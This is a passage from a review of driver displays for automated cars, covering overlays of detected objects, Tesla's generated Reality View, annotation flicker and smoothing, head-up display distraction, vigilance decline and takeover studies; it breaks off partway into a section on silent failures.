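Jansen and colleagues studied how people respond to visible errors over three days. They showed 50 people in the United States, all with a full or learner's licence, six eight-minute videos of real drives through the German city of Ulm, one each morning and evening. Participants imagined themselves in a car that drove without their help.

The overlay coloured vehicles blue, pedestrians and cyclists red, and traffic signs yellow. Icons above pedestrians showed whether the software expected them to cross. The researchers call the overlay an uncertainty visualization, but its colours did not show how sure the system was of each detection. The paper's introduction lists an icon for an unsure prediction, but its description of the design lists only icons for staying on the kerb, intending to cross and crossing. Participants saw the largely unfiltered output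 of two neural networks and had to infer much of the uncertainty from its mistakes.

| Average rating | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.78 | 3.92 |

Trust was significantly higher on the second and third days than on the first. Perceived safety also rose, from 0.94 on the first day to 1.60 on the third, on a scale from −3 to +3. Mental workload and self-rated situation awareness did not change significantly.

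The researchers suggest that repeated exposure may help people form realistic expectations. Their data do not establish this, because all participants saw the same kind of overlay, with no comparison group. Trust might have risen simply because participants sat through several rides without an accident. Everyone also watched the videos in the same order, so differences between the recorded drives could have affected the ratings.

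Participants rated the car's detection of pedestrians higher after some initial scepticism, although the networks did not improve over the three days. This change may have brought an overly pessimistic first impression closer to the truth, or made participants overconfident if their first impression was already accurate. The study cannot show which happened because it did not compare each person's trust with the number of errors in the videos.

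Written feedback from 25 participants shows that viewers can spot the overlay's misses on ordinary video. One participant reported that it missed several people at a bus stop and identified a moped rider very late. Another noticed that it marked a statue as a person. On an evening drive, it labelled many lights as signs. Ten of the 25 wrote that incorrect marks undermined their trust, and nine complained about clutter or rapid changes.

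Some participants suggested removing the icons for pedestrians' intentions, which they considered unreliable. Jansen and colleagues argue that unpopularity does not justify hiding uncertainty, since people need to see it to calibrate their trust. This is a good reason to reveal errors, but it does not justify showing all of them prominently all the time. Some participants found the overlay distracting even though they had nothing to do but watch the screen.

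### Tesla's Reality View

Tesla has moved away from showing individual detections. On 21 November 2026, it began rolling out version 15 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to a first group of customers in the United States. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that the new version includes Reality View, which replaces the drawn cars, lanes and objects on the centre screen with realistic, generated video, seen from a virtual camera above the car. Arrows show planned turns, and pins show planned parking spots.

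Drivers can show this view on the full screen, split the screen between it and a map, or show only the map. They can also tap a point to send the car there, which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said is most useful for choosing a drop-off point or parking space. Musk announced a wide release for December with Tesla's annual holiday update.

According to the release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), a single visualization replaces "all of the explicit model signals" and uses less computing power. The old display showed cars and lane lines explicitly, as separate objects. Each drawn car meant that the system had detected a car at that place, and the driver could check this against the road.

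Musk, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), says that an encoder compresses recent camera images into features, which a small generative model turns into the new video picture. Tesla says the network that drives the car also produces this view. The picture is therefore connected to the driving system, unlike an animation drawn from a map.

That connection does not let the driver work out what the system has detected. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb does not appear on the screen. The encoder may have failed to capture her, or the generator may have left her out even though the driving part of the network has the information it needs. If she does appear, either the features contain enough information to draw a person or the generator has filled in something plausible. In both cases, the driver cannot tell from the picture whether the car will slow down for her.

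People can easily draw the wrong conclusion from a generated scene. Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention* (2026) includes a post by an owner who was delighted that the software could "see" a chain-link fence and power lines. The video shows that the generator can draw a fence, but not that the car would avoid one in its path.

The old display did not show everything the car perceived either, as Tesla acknowledged in its manual. Even so, a driver who saw another car on the road but not on the old display had a specific reason to suspect a perception error. With generated video, the driver first has to decide whether the other car is missing because of a perception error or a fault in the picture.

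#### Delay and glitches

Early reports described the generated view as convincing but visibly flawed. Teslarati's reviewer at first found it hard to believe that no drone was following the car, but signs gave away that the image was generated, and textures shifted as the car moved. Jalopnik noted odd glitches and objects at the wrong scale in owners' clips. On the old display, an attentive driver might suspect an unstable detection when a car flickered. A change in one object is harder to interpret in the generated view if trees and buildings also shift.

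The reviewer also noticed a delay but did not consider it serious. Musk blamed limited computing power and said Tesla had a way to cut the delay by roughly 35%, but did not say how long it was. If it were 0.4 seconds, a car travelling at 10 metres per second would move 4 metres during the delay, or 2.6 metres after a 35% cut. A pedestrian who had just stepped off the kerb would appear to be standing still during that time.

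#### The case for and against the new view

The best argument for Reality View is that it shows the car's plans. techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* argues that the hardest part of supervising the system has always been working out what the car is about to do. Unlike a box around a detected vehicle, an arrow towards the wrong roundabout exit gives the driver time to intervene before the car turns.

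In *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, Nedelea finds the view particularly useful for parking, when the car moves slowly and the driver needs to know what is on every side. Sawyer Merritt, the driver in the article, could see which space the car had chosen. Tapping another space did nothing, so he had to switch to manual control, select the space and re-engage the system. Two other early owners said their cars tried to park in a bay reserved for disabled people. A pin could let a driver catch this mistake in advance.

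Jalopnik argues that generated pictures cannot replace the old display of the system's data and that owners are confused about which objects the car has detected. In its headline, it also accuses Tesla of drawing attention away from the road. Owners' posts do not show how common either problem is, but the concern about attention is plausible because a detailed moving scene on a centre screen gives drivers more to look at, and they must still watch the road at all times. The same update makes Tesla's camera-based attention monitoring less strict in the faster driving profiles.

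The two sides are partly discussing different features. Arrows and pins show the plan, and Tesla could put them on a drawn scene or an ordinary camera picture. The generated video makes the surroundings look realistic, but this does not help the driver judge whether the plan takes account of a particular pedestrian. The release is so recent that the evidence consists of company statements and first impressions, which cannot show whether drivers notice errors earlier or later than with the old display.

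#### Regulators' response

No European authority had banned Reality View by late November 2026, according to Motori Magazine's *Tesla guida assistita, voto UE rinviato al 15 dicembre* (2026). The article traces reports of a block to a prediction by one commentator, Julien Cadot. A possible European Union vote on 15 December concerns wider approval of Tesla's driving system, which uses a separate version of the software in Europe. A news search found no response to Reality View from NHTSA, the US regulator.

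UN rules for driver assistance could still affect Reality View. Sözcü's *Tesla'nın sevilen özelliğine yasak geliyor* (2026) reports that an early draft of changes to UN Regulation 171 considered a continuous display of how the system perceives traffic, lanes and obstacles. Some countries' representatives worried that drivers would watch the screen instead of the road. The text adopted in June 2026 instead calls for a display of the planned manoeuvre and limits more elaborate visualizations. On that account, Reality View's arrows are close to what the rule calls for, and its detailed moving scene is more likely to cause difficulty.

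### Is raw data more honest?

Raw data looks attractive beside a generated scene because a point cloud contains measurements instead of invented detail. But a point cloud does not show what the software concluded from those measurements. If a cluster of points represents a pedestrian, the driver can see that the lidar picked her up, but cannot tell whether the detector did. An object list accurately shows what the detector found, but omits any pedestrian the detector missed.

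To discover a miss, the driver needs to see both the object and the lack of a detection. The displays discussed so far differ in how much of this they provide:

| Display | If the detector misses a pedestrian, the driver sees | If the detector calls a van a bus, the driver sees |
|---|---|---|
| Object list or drawn detections | Nothing where she is standing | A bus |
| Point cloud alone | A cluster of points | No sign of the error |
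| Point cloud with labelled boxes | A cluster without a box | A box with the wrong label |
| Camera picture with marks | A person without a mark | An error only if vans and buses have different marks |
| Uncertainty signal for the whole car | A warning only if the system is unsure | A warning only if the system is unsure |
| Generated video | A person, or nothing | A van, a bus or something in between |

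A labelled point cloud contains both pieces of information, but the driver has to recognise the unlabelled cluster as a person. An untrained driver would struggle to do that with the distant pedestrian in the earlier example, who appears as only about 14 points, so in practice the missed detection remains hidden even though the display is accurate.

Reading a camera picture with marks takes much less skill. The participants in the three-day study noticed unmarked people at a bus stop after only a short explanation of the colours. They were comparing the overlay with ordinary video, in which anyone can recognise a person. With windshield marks, drivers can make the same comparison against the real street.

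Even these displays reveal a missed detection only if the system marks every object it detects. If the car has marked a pedestrian but is not going to stop for her, the driver can tell only from the car's planned path or motion.

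## Flickering and fast-changing annotations: distraction and fatigue

A display that marks every detected object makes missed objects easier to spot, but it also shows the driver more marks, each of which can change several times a second. Some of these changes reflect the traffic, while others come only from the detector. When a box vanishes only because of the detector, a driver who checks the screen to find out why looks away from the road without learning anything about the traffic.

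### Why marks change

The box around the pedestrian at the kerb can change for three reasons. If she starts to walk, her box moves with her, reflecting a real change in traffic. If she stands still and the box vanishes for a tenth of a second, the detector has missed her in one frame. This is flicker, as is a box that switches from "pedestrian" to "cyclist" and back. If the car gets closer and her box turns from amber to red, the display is escalating a warning, even though she may not have moved.

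An escalating warning can also flicker. Suppose marks turn red when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, and a pedestrian is 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second. If the speed estimate is off by up to 1 metre per second either way, the calculated time to collision ranges from 1.36 to 1.67 seconds, and the mark can alternate between red and amber from one frame to the next. Designers can prevent this with two thresholds, so that a mark turns red at 1.5 seconds but returns to amber only above 1.8. This delays the return to amber but not the warning.

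A box that vanishes because a pedestrian has walked behind a van looks the same on a screen as one that vanishes because of a detector error. The driver has to look at the road to tell them apart.

### How often marks flicker, and what smoothing costs

Assume that a detector finds an object in a fraction p of frames, misses it in the remaining fraction q, and makes each error independently of the last. At f frames per second, the mark appears or disappears this many times a second:

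changes per second = 2 × f × p × q

If an object is detected in 95% of frames at 10 frames per second, its annotation changes 2 × 10 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.95 times a second. Eight such objects produce 7.6 changes a second, or more than 27,000 an hour, even if nothing in the street moves. The display would be unpleasant to look at despite the high detection rate.

The usual remedy is to keep a mark on the screen until the detector has missed the object several times in a row. If the software waits for k misses, the mark disappears f × p × qᵏ times a second.

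| Misses in a row before the mark disappears | Average time between disappearances, object detected in 95% of frames | Same, object detected in 80% of frames | Longest time the mark can outlast the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 s | 0.6 s | 0.1 s |
| 2 | 42 s | 3.1 s | 0.2 s |
| 3 | 14 min | 16 s | 0.3 s |

Removing a mark only after three misses nearly eliminates flicker for the well-detected object, but the mark can stay for up to 0.3 seconds after the object has gone, while the car travels 3 metres. A false detection that lasts a single frame stays on the screen for 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1, so the driver is more likely to notice it. Designers can suppress these false marks by waiting for two or three detections before drawing one, but then the mark for a real pedestrian appears 0.1 or 0.2 seconds late.

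The 14-minute figure is a best case, because real errors are correlated. A detector that misses a half-hidden pedestrian in one frame will probably miss her in the next, since the picture has hardly changed. Suppose the detector still misses 5% of frames, but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so that gaps last a second on average. Without smoothing, her mark now disappears only once every 20 seconds, and the three-miss rule improves this very little, to about once every 25 seconds.

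Waiting for ten misses would extend the interval to about 52 seconds, but a mark could then remain for a second after the pedestrian has gone, while the car travels 10 metres. Smoothing works well on brief random errors, but it can do little about longer gaps without leaving marks where nobody is standing. It also hides the kind of failure that a supervising driver needs to know about.

### The argument for leaving flicker in

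Colley and colleagues ran a segmentation model on real street footage and deliberately left the flicker in the overlay to convey the model's uncertainty. They argue that viewers who see wrong categories and frequent changes can judge how well the car recognises objects, which should calibrate their trust rather than simply raise it.

Some of their participants found the flicker disturbing. One would have preferred outlines to filled shapes and wanted the flicker kept "to a minimum or best to none at all". Some participants in the three-day study by Jansen and colleagues had similar complaints.

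Flicker is a poor gauge of uncertainty, although Colley and colleagues are right that a perfectly steady overlay can make an unreliable detector look reliable. By the formula above, marks change most often, at 5 changes a second, when the detector finds an object in half of the frames. An object that it finds in 5% of frames produces as many changes as one it finds in 95%. A pedestrian whom the detector misses completely gets no mark, so nothing flickers.

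Flicker also draws attention to the objects that are hardest to detect, which are not necessarily the most dangerous. A parked car at the far end of the street may blink constantly while the cyclist beside the driver has a steady mark. If the car plans its path from tracked objects, which already persist through short gaps in detection, displaying the unsmoothed detections makes the car look less certain than it is. A steady mark with a dashed outline could show the same uncertainty with less movement.

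The real-footage study did not include a smoothed overlay, so it cannot show whether the flicker improved participants' judgement of the car or only annoyed them.

### Sudden changes and attention

Human vision is sensitive to things that suddenly appear or move, even at the edge of the visual field. This helps drivers when those things are hazards. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) had drivers look away from the road to do visual tasks of various lengths, then showed them a road scene and asked them to press a button if they detected a hazard. The time spent looking away affected neither how often they detected imminent hazards nor how fast they reacted. The researchers concluded that such hazards, when ahead and in view, capture attention automatically.

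Designers of warnings rely on the same reflex when they make a red frame pop up. A flickering box probably triggers it too, without helping the driver, and several boxes can draw attention away from the one warning that matters. This is an inference, because the experiment tested hazards, not display marks. Its reassuring result also applies only to imminent hazards straight ahead, and a pedestrian about to step out from the side may be much less conspicuous.

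Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice what one is looking at. In the best-known demonstration, more than half of the people counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla costume walk through the game. Viewers missed the unexpected figure more often in a version made of transparent, overlapping films, which resembles the way a head-up display superimposes graphics on the street.

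### A road test of text on a head-up display

De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard (2025), in *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS*, tested this with 24 drivers on a closed road in Virginia. Participants drove manually at 56 km/h, following a car 150 metres ahead. On most trials, they also read messages of one, two or three lines aloud from a head-up display. Meanwhile, they had to call out when they saw a child-sized mannequin at the roadside, a small grey wooden target or the lead car's third brake light, which came on for about two seconds.

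Each condition included 144 objects or lights to detect:

| Text on the head-up display | Missed | Detected late | Share missed or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 3.5% |
| One line | 9 | 5 | 9.7% |
| Two lines | 14 | 5 | 13.2% |
| Three lines | 15 | 7 | 15.3% |

Drivers detected significantly more when they had nothing to read. The researchers also conclude that detection got worse as the text got longer. The averages fit this conclusion, but none of the differences between one, two and three lines was significant.

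Eye tracking was available for 55 of the 60 missed or late detections. In 33 of them, the driver looked at the object for at least a tenth of a second but did not report it. Twenty-nine of these cases involved the brake light, which was in the centre of the driver's view. The other four involved the wooden target, and nobody missed the child.

These numbers contradict the common assumption that distraction mainly affects the edges of vision. However, the text overlaid the scene around the brake light, and the eye tracker recorded the direction of gaze, so some drivers whose eyes pointed at the light may have been focusing on the text, whose image was only about 3 metres away. The practical danger is the same either way. Drivers may have given the child priority, but the mannequin was also 1.2 metres tall, while the wooden target was only 18 centimetres.

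Only 8% of participants said they were rarely aware of the lead car's lights. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard take this as a sign that people overestimate their own awareness when they use a head-up display. Yet 80% of the same participants would not call the display safe to use while driving.

The text messages had nothing to do with driving, so the experiment probably overstates how distracting a useful hazard mark would be. It may also understate the distraction from moving graphics, because the text did not move or flash. The drivers were also steering, unlike a driver supervising automation. The experiment shows that a display in the line of sight can take attention from the road even when it keeps the eyes forward, but it did not measure how much attention a flickering box takes.

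### Clutter and marks that hide things

Marks can also cover hazards. A filled mark 1° wide on the windshield covers a strip about 0.9 metres wide 50 metres away, enough to hide an adult pedestrian. Thin outlines avoid most of this, but a driver who sees eight moving outlines still has to sort through them all.

Pilots had this problem before drivers did. In an early NASA experiment that de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard review, two of eight pilots using a head-up display failed to notice an aircraft taxiing onto their runway. The group was too small for statistical tests, and the instrument layout differed between the displays being compared. A later flight-simulator study used the same symbols on both displays, and pilots still responded more slowly to an unexpected aircraft with the head-up display.

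Later aviation research suggests that the effect occurs mainly with truly unexpected events and that symbols attached to real objects reduce it. But a "tunnel" drawn in the sky for pilots to fly through seemed to make it worse, because it was compelling to look at and matched nothing outside. A planned path drawn on the road could have the same drawback, because it isn't a real object either and a driver following it with their eyes may feel they are watching the traffic.

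For cars, the findings depend on what the graphics do. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite two studies in which boxes attached to hazards, such as pedestrians or a braking car, made drivers less likely to overlook them. They also cite a study in which drivers were more likely to hit the car in front when the display was in the middle of the windshield. Other research found that drivers steer better with graphics near the centre of view, so a display can improve lane keeping while making braking worse.

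A conventional head-up display seems less troublesome. Le and Shi (2025), in *User Study for In-Vehicle Displays*, tracked the eyes of 26 people driving a Volvo XC60 in real traffic, with and without a head-up display that showed speed, navigation and road signs. With the head-up display, drivers looked less at the lower displays, and their overall workload ratings did not change significantly. Some reported visual discomfort, and some had trouble with the navigation graphics. The display showed only a few slowly changing symbols, far less than an overlay that fills the street with coloured boxes.

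Selective marking, which Gao and colleagues propose, would also reduce flicker, because the number of changes rises in proportion to the number of marks.

### False alarms

A driver who sees many red marks and few real dangers will learn to ignore them, and may be right to do so. Suppose the car passes 1,000 pedestrians for every one who steps out dangerously, and the display marks 95% of the dangerous pedestrians in red but also 5% of the others. For every 1,000 pedestrians, it produces about 50 false red marks and one true one, so about 2% of red marks are correct.

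If the display falsely marked 0.5% of harmless pedestrians in red instead of 5%, about one red mark in six would be correct. The designer would probably have to raise the risk threshold to achieve this, and accept more missed dangers. Because real dangers are rare, it is hard to avoid mostly false marks even with a good detector.

If a red mark blinks on and off five times for the same harmless pedestrian, the driver experiences five false alarms instead of one. Preventing these repeated alarms is a better reason to smooth the annotations than making the display look tidy.

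False alarms also change what drivers expect. A meta-analysis cited by de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard found that drivers take about twice as long to detect completely unexpected events as ones they anticipate. A red mark should make a driver anticipate danger, but after 50 false ones it may lead the driver to expect none. That driver could then respond more slowly than someone with no display who is still watching the kerb.

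### Overload and underload

These distractions can occur in the first minute of a drive, but fatigue takes longer to develop and has more than one cause. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* distinguishes tiredness due to lack of sleep from fatigue caused by the task, which is active when the task demands too much for too long and passive when it demands too little.

A screen full of changing marks could cause active fatigue, because the driver has to keep checking and dismissing them. An hour of supervising a car that drives well on an empty motorway is more likely to cause passive fatigue. Removing marks should help an overloaded driver but could leave a bored one with even less to do.

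*Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compares supervising with manual driving and concludes that supervising brings out tiredness that active driving can mask. A driver who nods off after 30 minutes of supervising may therefore be tired from a bad night's sleep rather than from the display.

Average workload in Level 2 driving does not show which problem is more common. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in workload between manual and partially automated driving. However, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things with the automation on.

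Vasta and Biondi cite studies in which workload fell and others in which it rose, and such opposite results can produce an average near zero. They also excluded studies of new software and other interventions, so their result applies to ordinary automation and does not measure the effect of adding an elaborate overlay.

### Vigilance over a drive

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, usually declines with time. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reports that most of the decline in classic experiments happens in the first 15 minutes. The paper reviews 20 studies of partially automated driving, which it defines as Levels 1 to 3, and attributes the loss of vigilance mainly to underload.

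In one study, drivers responded to vibrations on the skin during a 60-minute drive on a real highway. They responded more slowly with automation than without it, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive. However, in simulator studies that asked drivers to look for a certain billboard or for red cars, responses did not slow significantly, although other measures suggested a loss of vigilance. Having a target to look for may itself keep people alert.

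The classic result for silent failures comes from the simulator study *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), in which participants monitored the road for hazards during a 40-minute automated drive. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, which is unusual when people have too little to do.

A follow-up experiment came close to varying the rate of visual change. Sixty licensed drivers supervised a simulated Level 2 car for 40 minutes in fog. Cars waiting at junctions came into view for about a third of a second each, one every two seconds for half the participants and one every four seconds for the rest. Participants had to press a button for each car that stuck out into their lane, as about 5% did. The automation gave no warning.

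Participants detected a smaller share of the dangerous cars at the faster rate and when they could not predict which side the next car would be on. Detection fell mainly between the first and second ten minutes. New Atlas reports that accuracy dropped by 7 to 21% over the whole drive. Lead author Eric Greenlee warns in Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) that drivers are not staying as alert as they need to, and that this "gets worse as time passes".

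The researchers interpreted the poorer detection at the faster rate as evidence of overload. Co-author Pat DeLucia also suggested, according to New Atlas, that people get used to the car driving and become complacent. The two explanations are compatible, but the task made overload more likely because participants had to judge a new car every two seconds from a glimpse of a third of a second, which few real roads require.

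The faster event rate lowered detection throughout the drive but did not significantly steepen the decline. More events made the task harder, but there was no clear sign that they tired people faster.

Another on-road study compared four cars with Level 2 systems: a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue. Over eight consecutive periods, drivers' performance on a detection task declined more with automation than in manual driving. Response times also differed between cars and were slowest in the Volvo, which the researchers attribute to interface design. The interfaces may be the cause, but the cars also differ in many other ways, including how well they steer, and the researchers didn't test different displays in the same car.

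Attention can also fall before fatigue sets in. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* measured brain responses and found less attention during short automated drives. It argues that lower demands on drivers do not necessarily free up attention for the road. A poor result at the end of an hour may therefore not be due to fatigue, so researchers have to compare it with results from the first few minutes.

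### Would a livelier display keep drivers awake?

Well-chosen additions to a display may help with underload. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* recorded brain activity during partially automated driving and suggests that messages could help in monotonous conditions. Unlike a flickering box, which the driver can only dismiss, a message about traffic ahead gives the driver something useful to think about.

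In *Boring but demanding*, Mishler and Chen (2023) compared three groups during partially automated driving: one with a driving-related secondary task, one with a task unrelated to driving, and a control group. Vigilance declined less in the group with the unrelated task. They conclude that infrequent, short breaks of this kind may help, and that both depleted resources and disengagement contribute to the decline.

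If drivers benefit from a rest from monitoring, a screen that gives them more to monitor is unlikely to provide it. The finding is hard to apply at Level 2, where nobody supervises the car while the driver takes a break. It is still evidence against the idea that any extra activity on a display keeps drivers alert.

### How use of the display changes over days

Drivers use a display differently on the fifth day than on the first, so Ulahannan tracked drivers' eyes over repeated simulator sessions and counted how often they looked at each type of information each day. A second study did the same around handovers of control, including an emergency handover and a planned one. His design allows for the possibility that drivers need different information while learning the system than once they know it, and he proposes displays that adapt.

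A drop in how often drivers look at the screen is hard to interpret by itself. A driver who checks it four times a minute in the first week and once a minute in the second may have learned to read it faster, or may have stopped checking whether the car has detected cyclists. Eye tracking can't distinguish this dangerous lapse from faster reading, so researchers would have to add perception errors on later days and see whether drivers still notice them.

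People who learn to ignore meaningless flicker will be less distracted, but they may also ignore it when a mark disappears because the car has lost track of a pedestrian. Neither the three-day study by Jansen and colleagues nor *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* can show whether a supervising driver would keep noticing errors, because the participants in both were passengers.

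### The untested link to fatigue

A literature search found no experiment that varied how often annotations changed during a long supervised drive, so the claim that flicker tires drivers is an inference. It rests on findings that more events to inspect make hazard detection worse, that reading a head-up display takes attention from the road, and that viewers dislike flicker. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* also lists poor display usability among the conditions that researchers have linked to declining vigilance, but the link comes from general research on vigilance.

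The inference could be wrong in either direction. Drivers might stop noticing the flicker within ten minutes, so that it does little harm to their alertness but teaches them to disregard the display. Or the effort of ignoring it might build up over hours, whereas the longest drive McWilliams and Ward reviewed lasted 60 minutes. Meaningless flicker is worth removing either way, because false alarms and needless glances do harm from the start of the drive.

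## Effects on taking over control

A needless glance at a screen is usually harmless because nothing happens during it. But if the car ahead brakes at that moment and the automation fails to respond, the glance can make the driver brake too late. A display can also help the driver respond faster by pointing out the hazard or a safe way past it. Which effect is larger depends on the step of the takeover and on whether the car has issued a takeover request.

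### The steps of a takeover

A driver who has been looking away must first look back at the road, then recognise the problem, choose between braking and steering, use the pedals or wheel, and bring the car back to a steady path and speed. These steps overlap, since a driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and still need several more to decide which way to turn it.

| Step | How a display can save time | How it can cost time |
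|---|---|---|
| Eyes to the road | An alert on the device the driver is looking at | A detailed picture that holds the driver's gaze |
| Recognising the problem | A mark on the hazard | Marks on harmless objects, or a mark that covers the hazard |
| Choosing an action | A sign that the next lane is free or occupied | A mark whose meaning the driver has to work out |
| Acting | An arrow that prompts immediate braking | A message that the driver waits to hear or read to the end |
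| Stabilising the car | A safe path drawn on the road | Marks that keep changing after the danger has passed |

Most evidence on the first step comes from drivers who were allowed to do other things. In *Interaction design for nomadic devices in highly automated vehicles* (2016), 33 drivers in a motorway simulator took over better when the takeover request also appeared on a mobile device. Seeing Machines' *Evaluating Head-Up Display Designs for Conditional Automated Driving* summarises a 2024 experiment in which people watched videos on a head-up display while the car drove. Pausing the video at uncertain moments led them to divide their attention between the video and the road, whereas an uncertainty bar beside the video distracted them and did not prompt them to check their surroundings. The summary reports effects on gaze, which may or may not improve takeovers.

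A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road, so a display can save time by drawing the driver's attention back to it only if the driver has stopped supervising. A poorly designed alert can also delay the driver later in the takeover. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier simulator experiment in which a few people waited for a warning sound to end before they took control, which led to a virtual crash.

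### Typical times and what a second costs

*Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet* (Eriksson, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) cites a literature review which found that drivers took a median of 2.5 seconds to resume control in urgent situations, though some took up to 15 seconds. Without time pressure, the medians were 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer. Colley and colleagues note that there is no standard way to record takeover time and the averages car manufacturers report range from 0.84 to 3.06 seconds. A display that shortens the average by half a second may do little for the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash.

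Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The driver starts braking 3 seconds after a hazard becomes visible, and the car then slows by 6 metres per second every second. These values are assumptions, not measurements. The car stops after

v × t + v² / (2a) = 30 × 3 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 90 + 75 = 165 metres

where v is the speed, t the time before braking and a the deceleration. If a mark on the hazard speeds up recognition by 0.7 seconds, it saves 21 metres. If the driver is looking at a screen for the first second, the glance costs 30 metres. The table applies these assumed times to a stationary car that comes into view 150 metres ahead.

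| Situation | Time before braking | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 3.0 s | 165 m | 48 km/h |
| Mark on the hazard | 2.3 s | 144 m | Stops 6 m short |
| One-second glance at a screen | 4.0 s | 195 m | 84 km/h |
| Glance, then help from the mark | 3.3 s | 174 m | 61 km/h |

The glance delays the driver by a full second only if the hazard appears just as the glance begins. A driver who looks at the screen for one second in every 20 will be looking down when 5% of hazards appear, and will lose half a second on average in those cases. Averaged over all hazards, the loss is 0.025 seconds, or less than a metre of travel. A mark that really saved 0.7 seconds every time would more than make up for this. The case for a display therefore depends mostly on whether it saves time when the automation fails, although a rare badly timed glance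 can still cause a serious crash.

### Marking the obstacle or the way past it

Eriksson and colleagues tested which kind of mark helps after a takeover request. Twenty-five people sat in a simulator while a Level 3 car drove along a motorway at 110 km/h. They played a game on a tablet and had been told they did not have to watch the road. When the car was 12 seconds from hitting a much slower vehicle, the seat vibrated to request a takeover.

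Faster cars were coming up in the left lane. In half of the events they were far enough back for the participant to overtake safely, and in the other half the participant had to brake and let them pass. In one drive, participants had only the vibration. In the other three, they also had AR marks:

- A blue sphere highlighted the slow vehicle.
- A green carpet covered the left lane when it was free, and a red barrier appeared along the lane markings when it was not.
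- A green arrow pointed left for a lane change, and a red arrow pointed backwards for braking.

| Display | Handled correctly, braking needed | Handled correctly, overtaking safe | Braked although overtaking was safe | Median time to change lanes, overtaking safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration only | 77.3% | 96.0% | 12.0% | 6.97 s |
| Sphere | 78.7% | 86.7% | 33.3% | 6.65 s |
| Carpet or barrier | 85.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 5.54 s |
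| Arrow | 84.0% | 100% | 6.7% | 5.54 s |

Participants did not look up or start steering significantly sooner with any of the marks. They looked at the windshield after about 1.5 seconds with every version. But the carpet and the arrow helped them choose what to do. With either one, participants changed lanes about 1.4 seconds sooner than with the vibration alone, and both differences were significant. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 44 metres in that time.

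The sphere did not produce this benefit, and needless braking was nearly three times as common with it as with the vibration alone. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that participants found the sphere's meaning unclear or took it as a sign of danger. This matters because many overlays, like the sphere, highlight an object without showing what to do about it.

The order of events may also have contributed. Braking and overtaking events strictly alternated in every drive except the one with the sphere, so participants could have guessed what was coming in the other three. Each percentage is based on only about 75 events, so the rise from 77.3% to 85.3% amounts to six events. The paper reports no significance tests for these percentages.

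An earlier experiment by Lorenz, Kerschbaum and Schumann (2014) used a green AR carpet to show a safe path and a red one to show a path to avoid. According to Eriksson and colleagues, drivers again made better decisions with AR than without it, but their initial reaction times did not differ significantly.

Lindemann, Muller and Rigoll (2019), in *Exploring the Use of Augmented Reality Interfaces for Driver Assistance*, tested AR on a simulated windshield in three urban takeovers at short notice. AR improved steering and lowered workload, but participants reacted more slowly with it when they only had to brake or accelerate quickly. A likely explanation is that a path drawn on the road helps drivers steer around an obstacle but gives them one more thing to look at when they only need to press a pedal.

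### More information, in AR or in one place

Stojmenova Pečečnik and Sodnik (2022), in *Increasing Driver's Situational Awareness in Semi-automated Vehicles Using a Head-up Display*, compared an ordinary head-up display in a fixed place with an AR version that also highlighted things in the street, testing a sparse and a full version of each. Thirty people drove a simulated Level 3 car from a suburb to a city centre four times, with four takeover requests on each trip. While the car was driving, they played an arithmetic game on a phone.

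Participants reacted fastest with the full version of the ordinary display, but they spent the least time looking away from the road with the full AR version. The display that best keeps drivers' eyes on the road therefore does not necessarily produce the fastest reactions.

The full versions showed the distance to the car ahead and indicated when it was too short. In both formats, participants spent less time driving dangerously close to other cars when they used the full version. This suggests that the benefit of well-chosen extra information can outweigh the clutter it adds, at least when drivers have a few seconds' notice.

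The researchers' final design kept the ordinary display and used AR for navigation directions. During a takeover, the AR also puts boxes around road users who might affect safety. The researchers also lengthened the takeover notice from 5 to 15 seconds, so any improvement in takeovers could come from the extra time rather than the boxes. In early results from a second experiment, participants drove better overall with the new display than with only a dashboard, mainly because they kept to speed limits.

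### Silent failures

In a silent failure, the driver has to recognise the problem without a takeover request, and this step can take the longest. Most takeover research is nevertheless about requests. Stojmenova Pečečnik and Sodnik reviewed displays for conditionally automated cars and found that most of the work dealt only with the period around a takeover request.

*Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (2022) is the experiment most relevant to drivers who supervise automation. Fifty-two people supervised a partially automated car on a simulated city drive, one group with an AR head-up display and the other with a baseline display. The car malfunctioned twice without a request to intervene, once in controlling its speed and once in steering.

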